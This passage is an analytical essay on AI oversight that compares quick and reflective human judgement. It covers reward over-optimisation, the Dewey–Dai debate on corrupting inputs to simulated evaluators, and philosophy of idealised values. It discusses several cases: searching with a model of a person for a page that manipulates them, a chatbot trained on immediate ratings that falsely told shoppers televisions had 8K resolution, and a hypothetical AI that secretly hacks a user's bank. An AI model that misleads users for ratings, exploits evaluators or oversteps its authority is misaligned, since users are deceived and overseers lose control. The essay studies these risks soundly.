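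The interviews are more informative. One participant confidently shared a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful and found it confusing.

These later judgements were more reflective in that some drew on experience and checking. But people mostly described learning that an answer was worse than it had seemed, and rarely described coming to want something different from a chatbot. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also couldn't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. Repeatedly asking people to reconsider may also have made them more critical.

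Experts' ratings vary as well. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system, and the seventh was written by people and was the same both times. Each survey took 20 to 30 minutes, or about three to four minutes per idea.

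The reliability of the overall score for the repeated idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two occasions. The score rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. An individual's score would have had to change by more than 4.4 points for the researchers to be confident that the change was real. They found no clear change in how much weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity, so most of the variation looks like noise around a stable standard. Some participants may have read or thought about the subject between ratings, but the study didn't measure this, so the second rating can't be assumed to be better informed or more considered.

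Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first-round ratings and used it to choose six ideas for each person from a pool of 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. But people also rated the repeated idea 0.44 points higher in the second round, although it had not changed. When the researchers subtracted each person's shift on that idea, the improvement disappeared (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). This correction is imprecise because it relies on a single repeated idea per person, and nearly half of the AI ideas appeared in both rounds. Without the repeated idea, however, the researchers could easily have mistaken more generous scoring for better ideas.

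### Why choosing the top score widens the gap

A reliability of 0.59 limits how much a designer can learn from one rating. If each rating is the person's stable opinion plus independent noise, a single rating correlates with the stable opinion at √0.59, or about 0.77. Its correlation with the person's reflective verdict could be lower, since they might give up their stable opinion after more thought.

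A correlation of around 0.8 may sound high enough, but it leaves a growing gap when a system uses quick scores to choose among many options. Suppose that every option has a quick score *Q* and a slow score *S*. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*. Among options with a quick score of *q*, the average slow score is

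E[*S* | *Q* = *q*] = *ρq*

If the highest quick score among *n* options averages *m*ₙ, the slow score of that option averages *ρm*ₙ, so the average gap between them is (1 − *ρ*)*m*ₙ. With *ρ* = 0.8, the best of 10 options by quick score averages 1.54 on the quick score and 1.23 on the slow one. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24 on the quick score and 2.59 on the slow one. The gap grows from 0.31 to 0.65, even though the quick judgements are equally accurate in both cases.

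An option gets the highest quick rating partly because it is good and partly because the quick judgement overrated it. A larger pool contains both better options and larger errors. If a hospital chose among 1,000 allocation rules by Ruth's quick ratings, it would still get a better rule on average than if it chose among ten, but that rule would fall further short of its rating.

Asking the same question several times and averaging the ratings reduces random error. With a reliability of 0.59, the average of four independent ratings would correlate with the stable opinion at about 0.92, compared with 0.77 for a single rating. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that Ruth makes every time. If she never thinks about how long dialysis patients live, even an average of 100 quick ratings won't reflect it.

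### Rare but very large errors

In the bell-curve model, very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that one option in 1,000 hits a blind spot that raises its quick score by 10 points, though its slow score is no better than average. One point is the standard deviation of the slow scores. The table compares the two cases.

| Options to choose from | Winner's quick score, bell-curve errors | Winner's slow score, bell-curve errors | Winner's slow score, with rare large errors |
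|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.1 |

A pool of ten options rarely includes an overrated one, but a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If one is present, it will almost certainly be chosen. Enlarging the pool therefore helps at first and then does harm, a pattern that the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation. A designer could easily miss this danger, because the rare errors lower the overall correlation between quick and slow scores only from 0.80 to about 0.76.

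Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a system that optimises a score *V* + *X*, where *V* is an option's true value and *X* is an independent error. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows.

Suppose a system accepts only options that score above a threshold, and the designer keeps raising the threshold. If the errors in the scores have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average for all options, because an extreme score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from great value. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising.

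A common safeguard in RLHF penalises a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could very rarely produce hugely overrated text, which would raise its average reward while barely changing its overall behaviour. They examined two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for those two. But with light-tailed errors, the safeguard was shown to work only if the errors are also independent of true value, which they think is probably false in practice.

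A corrupting input could cause a rare, very large error in a simulated evaluator's ratings. Capping the rating scale limits the size of the error and rules out the worst mathematical case. But on a scale that stops at 100, a manipulative plan rated 100 still beats an honest plan rated 95.

### Training a model on immediate ratings

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers optimise immediate ratings. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using another language model to play the customer and rate the service. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their requirements. In the main simulation, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the benefit to the customer fell.

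The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Result with human shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
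|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers' first ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, so those ratings alone would not have shown that the chatbot trained on immediate ratings often misled shoppers. In one example from the study, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

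This is close to the case of a simulated evaluator with too little time, since a model's quick verdicts shaped the first chatbot's behaviour. But the second rating reflected more information, not necessarily more thought. Even a brief look at the product's specifications would have helped the shoppers, while more time to consider the chatbot's false claim might not have.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

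Social media feeds offer a test of the selection argument outside the laboratory, because they choose posts largely by predicting whether users will engage with them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with what 806 Twitter users said they wanted. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

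Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. If engagement and stated preference were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, picking the more engaging of two random tweets would raise stated preference by about 0.45 standard deviations. Under that model, choosing by engagement could lower stated preference only if the correlation were negative. The comparison is rough because the recent tweets came from accounts users had already chosen, so they weren't a random sample of what the algorithm could have shown.

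The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets they had for each user and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. These stated preferences are not necessarily the users' reflective values, because each was a single answer in a long survey, and a user might decide after more thought that they should hear from the other side.

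In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured what people care about more broadly, by asking 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts tended to conflict with their stated values (−0.15). This second correlation was clearly negative for Democrats (−0.23) but close to zero for Republicans, and it was slightly positive for Republicans in a second study.

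People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to showed almost no such match. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and their records of individual engagement come from only 149 people. If it is right, much of the mismatch comes from rewarding replies that are objections, rather than from how quickly people judge. Likes are a better signal because they at least roughly indicate approval.

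## The argument that short limits prevent value drift

The shoppers in the television experiment would have rated the chatbot more accurately if they had known more. The argument for short limits concerns a different risk, that a person who thinks for long enough may come to want something else.

Ruth's bad year is an example of value drift. She thought alone for so long that she decided the patients weren't real. In an hour, she would hardly have had time to grow lonely or to build one odd conclusion on another. If a fresh copy of Ruth took the next question, it would start with her original values.

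Starting afresh stops small changes from adding up. Suppose each hour of isolated thought shifts one of Ruth's values by an amount *d*. After *n* hours, the total shift is typically about *d*√*n* if the hourly shifts go in random directions, and *dn* if they all go the same way. A working year of 2,000 hours would then shift the value about 45 times as far as one hour if the directions are random, and 2,000 times as far if they are all the same. Two thousand copies of Ruth with an hour each do as much thinking in total, but the value shifts by only *d* in each copy.

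People also know far more about how an hour of thinking affects someone's values than about how centuries of it would. Most people still have the same values after an hour of reading or arguing. Nobody has thought about morality for 10,000 years, and few would trust the conclusions of a research team that had spent even ten years locked in a house without internet access. A simulation could be more disturbing than the house, since the people in it would know that somebody could adjust their moods and tiredness. An hour is also easier to test, because designers can give the real Ruth an hour with a question and check whether she still cares about the same things. Running 2,000 such tests would take no more of her time than a single test lasting a working year.

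A good argument that short limits prevent value drift has to cover which questions the copies receive, as well as how long they get. Ten copies of a mathematician could probably spend a week each on ten theorems without their values changing, because theorems give them little reason to reconsider what they care about, while a long enquiry into morality does give them such a reason.

### A chain of harmless questions

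Daniel Dewey, in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, sketches an argument of this kind. Dewey found Christiano's approach promising and was replying to one of its critics. Both thought it unsatisfying to keep fixing problems with a design until nobody can think of any more, and Dewey wanted to show what a positive reason for confidence might look like. With Ruth as the simulated person, the argument runs as follows:

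1. Define a set of questions that might naturally reach the system from the outside world.
2. Give a reason to think that these questions are very unlikely to change Ruth's values significantly in one hour.
3. Extend the set to include every question she would write if she spent an hour splitting one of them into smaller questions, every question she would get by splitting those, and so on.
4. Give a reason to think that she never deliberately turns a harmless question into a corrupting one.
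5. Add a defence against corrupting questions that arise by accident.
6. Conclude that no question in the extended set is corrupting, so the system never contains a copy of Ruth whose values have drifted.

This is a proof by induction. If *Q*₀ is the set of starting questions, each round of splitting gives a larger set:

*Q*ₖ₊₁ = *Q*ₖ ∪ split(*Q*ₖ)

If nothing in *Q*₀ is corrupting and splitting never adds anything corrupting, then nothing in any later set is corrupting, however large *k* becomes. Even if the copies together did a million years of thinking, the argument would depend only on a claim about what happens to one person in one hour.

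### Go problems and pages of text

The argument seems clearly right for some subjects. Dewey's examples are unproved mathematical conjectures and problems in the board game Go. Suppose someone asks whether black can capture a group of stones. A copy of Ruth uses her judgement to pick out the promising moves, then asks other copies about the positions they lead to. Every question in the chain is about a Go position, and no Go position will make her care less about children or otherwise corrupt her values, so she doesn't have to be careful about how she splits the problem.

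This argument depends on the copies sending each other only Go positions. If a copy could attach a note explaining why the problem wasn't worth solving, the others would be reading arguments again.

Value questions need text. Dewey trusted the starting questions on the grounds that almost no naturally occurring single page would corrupt someone's values within an hour. This is plausible for the pages people ordinarily come across.

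Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked Dewey what "naturally occurring" meant and how the system would recognise such a page. Dewey answered that it meant anything that could reach the system from the rest of the world. The system doesn't need to recognise these pages, because they are only the starting point of the induction. But their safety depends on who else is writing them, and Dewey conceded that other powerful reasoners could produce a page that corrupts a person within the hour. Dewey wanted a much better answer than "I guess it's fine" before anyone ran such a system.

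This is a large concession. Christiano usually assumes that his designs must compete with other AI systems that have comparable resources, so he did not have in mind a world without powerful reasoners. Such a world is also harder to imagine now, because people routinely read text written by AI systems.

Dai added that an attacker may not need to be a powerful reasoner, since a model of the person and a fairly crude search could be enough. Suppose that one page in 100 million would corrupt Ruth. If she read a random page every hour for a 40-year career, her risk would be less than one in a thousand. A program that imitated her reactions and tested 1,000 pages a second would get through 100 million in about 28 hours. The designers have to build something like this program anyway, because their system works by predicting her. Anyone who obtained a copy could use it to search for the bad page.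 The time limit would help little, since the search would select pages that work within an hour.

Dai concluded that the designers would need a bigger technological lead over everyone else than Dewey had supposed. Nobody knows how big a lead they would need, so it is hard to be confident that any given lead is enough.

### Bad ideas that copies pass on in good faith

Dewey thought that Ruth would have to work hard to turn a harmless question into a corrupting one, and that she wouldn't want to unless something had already corrupted her. Dai replied that the copies must pass on what they have worked out if they are to match one person thinking for days or years. Even a copy with good intentions may reach a philosophical conclusion that is wrong and damaging, believe it, and send it to the others as a discovery.

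For example, a copy of Ruth might be asked what makes a year of life worth having. She spends most of an hour deciding that a year counts only if the patient will achieve something with it, and writes out her reasons. Each later copy starts with Ruth's original values, but she inherits the argument so far and can spend her own hour extending it. After 2,000 such steps, the conclusion could be as strange as anything Ruth might have reached in a year alone.

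The answers that come back up the tree are also a risk, because each copy reads them and Dewey's extended set covers only the questions sent down. A copy near the bottom might ignore her task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the copy above is persuaded, she passes it on. The answers that reach the top are then selected partly for being hard not to repeat, whether or not they are true.

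A group can also go wrong when none of its members are corrupted, as it did when one copy of Ruth described her values and another planned for them. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano writes that people can't avoid such mistakes just by being sensible, and need to understand which kinds of optimisation leave the user unable to correct the system. So even if every step of Dewey's argument holds, it rules out drifted copies but doesn't guarantee fidelity.

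### How small risks add up

Dewey's starting questions are "very unlikely" to cause drift, which leaves some risk each time. If each call to a copy carries an independent risk *ε*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If each call has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million calls is 63%. Christiano uses the same rate as an illustration, imagining that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He discussed with a reader a tree of 1.1 billion copies, each working for one day. At that rate, about 1,100 of the copies would have such a day. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, the risk per copy would have to be under one in 110 billion.

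Whether one bad copy among a billion affects the answer at the top depends on how persuasive corrupted copies are. Suppose the tree has ten levels, every copy above the lowest level reads answers from ten others, and each copy has its own one-in-a-million risk of going wrong. The table shows how the result changes with the chance that a corrupted copy's answer corrupts the copy that reads it.

| Chance that a corrupted answer corrupts its reader | Chance that the copy at the top is corrupted |
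|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 5 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | About 88% |

Each copy reads ten answers, so the proportion of corrupted copies grows from one level to the next if a bad idea has more than a one in ten chance of persuading each reader. Below that threshold, bad ideas mostly die out at higher levels. A dull mistake about waiting times would probably fall below it, but a gripping argument about the meaning of life might not.

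To deal with accidents, Dewey suggested running the process with many different sources of random variation and taking a vote. If each of three copies independently fails with probability *p* = 1/1,000, the majority fails with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. Larger votes do much better. With nine copies the majority fails about once in eight trillion votes, so a system that put 1.1 billion questions to the vote would have about a one in 7,000 chance of a single failure.

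Those figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Christiano points out that if a clever argument can persuade one copy of him to sabotage the work, it would persuade all ten copies if they saw it. Dai made a similar point to Dewey, that the simulated person may be prone to certain wrong arguments, by nature or because of their strange situation.

Suppose that 90% of the one-in-1,000 risk comes from chance and 10% from arguments that persuade every copy. A majority vote of three copies cuts the chance part to about two in a million but leaves the shared part at one in 10,000. Over 1.1 billion votes, all the copies would agree on a corrupted answer roughly 110,000 times. Adding more voters wouldn't remove any of these cases, and a designer who looked only at the votes would trust these results most because they were unanimous.

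Questions about values also tend to lack a single right answer, so they are harder to settle by vote. If a question has 99 acceptable answers and one terrible one, three copies will usually give three different answers, and none will have a majority. The copies would then have to discuss which to choose, which uses up part of each copy's hour and gives a corrupted copy a chance to persuade the others.

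### Yesterday's answer in today's question

Dewey's argument covers only one use of the system. Dai noted that after the first use, the world contains the system's output, which isn't naturally occurring in the sense the argument needs and may affect later questions. The designers would have to either stop all information from passing from the first answer to the next question, or show that the system remains safe in combination with whatever part of civilisation the information passes through.

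Someone could exploit this deliberately. On Monday, a user asks which kinds of evidence tend to change doctors' minds about organ allocation. On Tuesday they ask how people come to feel that an old commitment was a mistake, and on Wednesday they ask for help making an essay more vivid. None of these requests would harm Ruth in an hour, but together the answers could help the user write a page that would, and submit it on Thursday.

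Dewey found this the most interesting of Dai's objections and said it was apparently the biggest one to the structure of the argument. He had described his sketch as "frustratingly informal" from the start. When Dai said that any similar argument would probably face the same problems, Dewey replied that he had no good response and would think about it. He had only wanted to show that an argument for confidence was possible, and the Go example does show that for at least one narrow subject.

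Dai doubted that it could be extended to philosophical questions without a deep understanding of metaphilosophy, meaning how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it go right. Without that, Dai couldn't see how anyone could show that a system would handle philosophical arguments correctly. Dewey asked which kind of AI design could make the best use of such knowledge. Dai said this depended on the form the knowledge took, and suggested two forms but thought neither very plausible. The first was instructions that let a person process philosophical arguments safely, but ordinary language is imprecise and human minds have unknown weaknesses. The second was formal algorithms for philosophy, which would be far from anything now known. Dai allowed that some counterintuitive approach might still work. More recently, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending people against AI-powered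 persuasion may also require solving metaphilosophy, and that this could take several decades.

None of this is a reason to give Ruth a year instead. Dai said that the same weaknesses in people, including value drift, are also a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, and that Christiano had done more than almost anyone else to acknowledge them. Someone who thinks alone for a year can also have a bad epiphany, and there may be nobody to outvote her.

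### Limiting what a copy may read

If voting can't stop an argument that persuades every copy, the designers could try to ensure that no copy ever receives such an argument. *Universality and security amplification* proposes this. Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. He hopes that a group can divide any large question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. If the simplest attack on one person has complexity *k*ᴬ, and the group can reduce every question to pieces of complexity *k*⁰, the condition is

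*k*⁰ < *k*ᴬ

The group is then harder to attack than any of its members, and a group made of such groups should be harder still.

Researchers call this low-bandwidth oversight. In the high-bandwidth version, Ruth reads as much as she can within her time limit. In the low-bandwidth version, she sees only very short messages from a fixed list, though she can pass longer material along unread. She might receive "Which of [file A] and [file B] shows the longer wait?" Each bracket stands for a patient's record that she doesn't open. She asks for the waiting time in each file and for a comparison of the two numbers. Other copies do the same with smaller parts of the files, so the group uses the whole record although nobody reads all of it.

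Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* by how unlikely he would be to think of it:

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *μ*(*Q*)

where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability that he would produce *Q* if someone asked him for a random question. One of his ways of producing a question is to imagine a larger one and take a piece of it. A piece that fits many larger questions is therefore more probable, and so simpler. "When did it happen?" could be part of asking whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If the group splits each question into 16 pieces, each piece has to conceal about five bits of information about the original, which is like leaving 32 equally likely originals to choose from. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one.

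He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ combinations of two words and 10²⁸ combinations of seven, so the range runs roughly from a two-word phrase to a short sentence.

The lower figure is small enough to test. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On those figures, ten testers would need between 18 days and five years to do the equivalent of 10⁸ random trials. He would be surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful person. But he was thinking of an AI researcher or futurist briefed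 on every danger anyone could think of, and Ruth might be easier to attack.

With so few possible messages, the designers wouldn't need a simulation. They could ask a person to answer each of the 100 million messages in advance, then look the answers up. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 420 people working for a year. Value drift within a copy would then be impossible, because looking up a stored answer involves no deliberation. But all the system's information about Ruth's values would have to come from these quick judgements about fragments, the way the system combines them, and whatever it can learn from other sources.

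Christiano later wrote that dividing up the work this way can't provide the extra security on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible.

### Large pieces or small ones

Some abilities are lost when a task is divided into small pieces. Christiano credits Dai with the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one, but can't explain how, and has to see the sentence to use the skill. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". A translator who reads the whole sentence picks the right meaning without noticing a choice, while one who sees only the word has to guess. If the group keeps dividing the task, it may lose its knowledge of French and be able only to suggest using a dictionary.

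Christiano proposes to divide tasks anyway and accept the loss. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", someone who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by learning from outside sources, including human experts. This might work for translation, since dictionaries, grammars and translators exist.

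In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that the same loss affects the skills meant to keep the system safe. When trying to be helpful while leaving someone else in control, Dai builds up a picture of the person, uses it to work out what they meant, and then weighs the request against their morals and their control over what happens. Much of this relies on knowledge and judgement that people can't put into words, and that a copy who sees only a fragment can't use. Dai expects such copies to take requests too literally and to miss ambiguities, because someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings.

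In Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money. The system hacks into the user's bank undetected, because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that a capable system should easily avoid. He thought it would be more serious if the system hid the theft because it expected the user to object, and that an honest mistake wouldn't stop the user from correcting the system. The disagreement is partly about how well a system must understand a person for its mistakes to stay small enough to correct.

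The discussion gives some support to Dai's view that the necessary knowledge is subtle. Christiano explained that copies should ask what to do given their best guess about the user's values, rather than which behaviour is best according to those values, because the first question leaves room to find out more. Dai and another reader had both misunderstood this even though they had the whole post, so a copy who received seven words of it would be unlikely to do better.

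Learning from outside experts has the same difficulty. A large piece of material might corrupt the expert who sees it, and the system would then learn from someone whose values had changed. But if the system shows the expert only small pieces, it won't get the knowledge that depends on seeing the whole. Dai saw no safe way for a system to learn corrigibility.

Ruth's kidney case illustrates the choice. With an hour to read both patients' full records, she might notice that seven years of waiting is most of the time the older patient can expect to live, but she might also read a letter written to manipulate her. If she sees one fact at a time, she can't read the whole letter, but she also won't see how long the wait is relative to the patient's life expectancy unless another copy thinks to compare the two numbers. A commenter on Dai's post wondered whether some intermediate amount of information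 would make the copies both safe and competent enough. Christiano's estimates don't settle this, because the number of questions he would trust and the number he wouldn't are 22 orders of magnitude apart.

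## The argument that short limits lose what the person would endorse

If a copy of Ruth never compares the seven-year wait with how long dialysis patients live, she won't know that she has missed anything, and her verdict will still be her own. Anyone who says the limit has deprived her of something has to explain why the verdict she would reach with more time and information should count for more than the one she gives now. Moral philosophers have proposed several explanations. They agree that first reactions need checking but disagree about what the checking involves, and so about how much of it can be done in an hour.

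### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) compares people's sense of justice to their sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong before they can state the rule it breaks. To find the rules behind moral judgements, Rawls starts from "considered judgements", which people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. He leaves out judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result.

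The conditions for a considered judgement don't include long deliberation. In an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls even requires the judgement to be intuitive, meaning that the person doesn't work it out from a principle. But he also requires a careful inquiry into the facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists being reasonably well informed as part of the ability to decide correctly. Ruth's 20-second answer doesn't meet this requirement because she doesn't know what seven years on dialysis means, though her one-hour answer might.

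A judgement that passes can still be revised. Ruth next looks for principles that would explain her considered judgements, and adjusts the principles or the judgements until they agree. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium. Suppose she tries the principle that a kidney should go where it adds the most years of life. It fits her choice of the 35-year-old, but it also means choosing a 45-year-old with no children over a 50-year-old with four small children, which she dislikes. She can drop the principle, add an exception for parents, or decide that her dislike was a mistake. Rawls thinks people are especially likely to give up a judgement if they find an explanation for it that makes them trust it less.

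Ruth reaches what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium if she considers only principles close to what she already believes and smooths out a few irregularities. She reaches a wide equilibrium if she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt and all the relevant arguments, and her sense of justice then "may or may not undergo a radical shift". Rawls says moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, though he doubts that anyone can reach it.

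An hour is short even for the narrow kind. If Ruth checked five principles against 40 cases and spent 30 seconds on each check, she would need 100 minutes before she revised anything. She would have to return to the cases after each revision, and she would still not have heard any arguments from someone who disagreed with her.

A time limit may also keep an evaluator from reporting her doubts. Rawls discards hesitant judgements at the start, and critics think this can distort the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. If that person discards the hesitant judgements, reflection can't build on them. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues for including such judgements, since the person can reject them later. An evaluator in a hurry will tend to report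 whatever she is surest of. Ruth's unease about the seven-year wait might be faint at first and grow only as she reads.

Some philosophers give a person's starting judgements a presumption in their favour, while others, such as Michael DePaul, allow the person to abandon them completely, as a convert to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche might. If the person at the start would not have accepted the conversion as an improvement, it counts as value drift, even though it may lead to a good wide reflective equilibrium. The theory of wide reflective equilibrium, which gives long reflection its authority, therefore does not protect against drift.

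### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires rather than judgements. He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at appropriate times, without pressure from anyone else's values. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants.

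The process mainly targets associations that people picked up by accident in childhood. Suppose Ruth's mother died when Ruth was nine, and the thought of any parent in danger has alarmed her ever since. In the kidney case, the three children have another parent and two grandparents living nearby. Ruth could learn this in a minute, but reading it once may not weaken a reaction she has had for 40 years, just as reading accident statistics rarely cures a fear of flying. She might have to return to it over several weeks. If her pull towards the parent then faded, Brandt would conclude that its original strength was irrational. If it stayed just as strong, he would consider it rational for her.

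An hour is long enough to take in the information but too short for the repetition Brandt thinks is needed. If he is right, a designer could give Ruth a complete file on both patients and still get a verdict that rests on an old association.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, objects that this process is closer to conditioning than to reasoning, so it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The objection matters for simulating the process. If Ruth's concern for the children fades after she pictures the grandparents 30 times, she may have seen that it was exaggerated, or the repetition may have dulled it. Dulling would also weaken a concern she had good reason to keep.

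### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, a person's good is what this improved self would want the ordinary self to want.

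The improved self's role is to advise the actual person. Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty, so what he would want for himself doesn't matter. The philosopher Donald Hubin gives an example that shows why this kind of advice should be based on the facts rather than on the person's beliefs. A friend who wants to make money asks which shares to buy, and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. If the adviser knows that the shares will crash, it would be perverse to recommend them because of her belief, since she asked what will make money, not what she believes will.

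Ruth's one-hour answer is like the friend's belief about Megamotors if some further fact would have changed it. A Ruth-Plus who had worked on a transplant ward and knew how each operation would turn out could tell her whether one would. Ruth-Plus would also know how Ruth's mind works and how little time Ruth has. If Ruth tends to misjudge complicated cases when she hurries, Ruth-Plus's best advice might be a simple rule that Ruth can apply reliably, even though Ruth-Plus would not use it herself.

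Railton's theory fits the kidney case less well than the case of Lonnie, whose drink affects only himself. For moral questions, Railton appeals to what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Ruth would not meet that standard if she were fully informed but cared too much about children. More knowledge would make her a better guide to her own values, but it would not make her impartial between the patients.

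### Why there may be no single ideal self

These theories base the authority of slow judgement on one standpoint, that of the person with all the facts. Velleman (1988), a critique of Brandt, argues that having all the facts isn't a single state of mind, because a person can represent the same fact in many ways. Ruth could think of the older patient's wait as seven years, as about 1,100 sessions attached to a machine, or as a film of one bad afternoon on the ward. All three are accurate, but they would probably move her by different amounts. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't help, since a film of the children would be vivid too.

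David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether one person can know what different lives are like from the inside. Ruth might need that knowledge to compare two lives properly. But part of the experience of waiting for a kidney is not knowing whether one will come, and she can't fully have that experience while remembering the outcome. Designers could wipe her memory between lives and then restore everything at once, but Sobel doubts that this would leave her in a good position to judge. She might also come to see an ordinary human life as hopelessly limited, and want her former self to die, as some people would want to die after severe brain damage.

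Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), focuses on how the information would change the person. Learning enough can alter someone's temperament and concerns as well as their opinions. If a year on the ward made Ruth tougher and less easily moved, her later verdict would reflect that tougher outlook. Rosati argues that knowing more doesn't by itself give the later Ruth authority over the earlier one.

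Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) argues that idealising a person involves more than giving them information. The process can also vary in starting mood, companions, order of arguments and stopping point, and different versions may lead to different values. Ruth could ask an idealised self which method to trust, but she would first have to decide how to idealise that self. Carlsmith concludes that people may at some point have to choose what to value, because no fact about their idealised selves settles it.

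Rawls had already suggested that the starting judgements or "the course of reflection itself" might affect where a person ends up. He also asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique and whether anyone could reach it, but left all these questions aside as "far beyond our reach". The number of possible courses is large, since a person can hear even ten arguments in 3,628,800 different orders.

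If longer reflection could lead Ruth to many different answers, the case against a short limit would be weaker, but it would not collapse. Suppose designers could run 100 copies of her for a year each, varying the order of the arguments and the people each copy talks to. If 95 of them rejected her one-hour verdict for the same reason, it would be hard to deny that the limit had lost something she would endorse. They might well agree that much on whether dialysis patients' life expectancy matters. If they split evenly over whether parents deserve priority, there would be no single reflective verdict for the limit to lose.

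### When more thought makes a judgement worse

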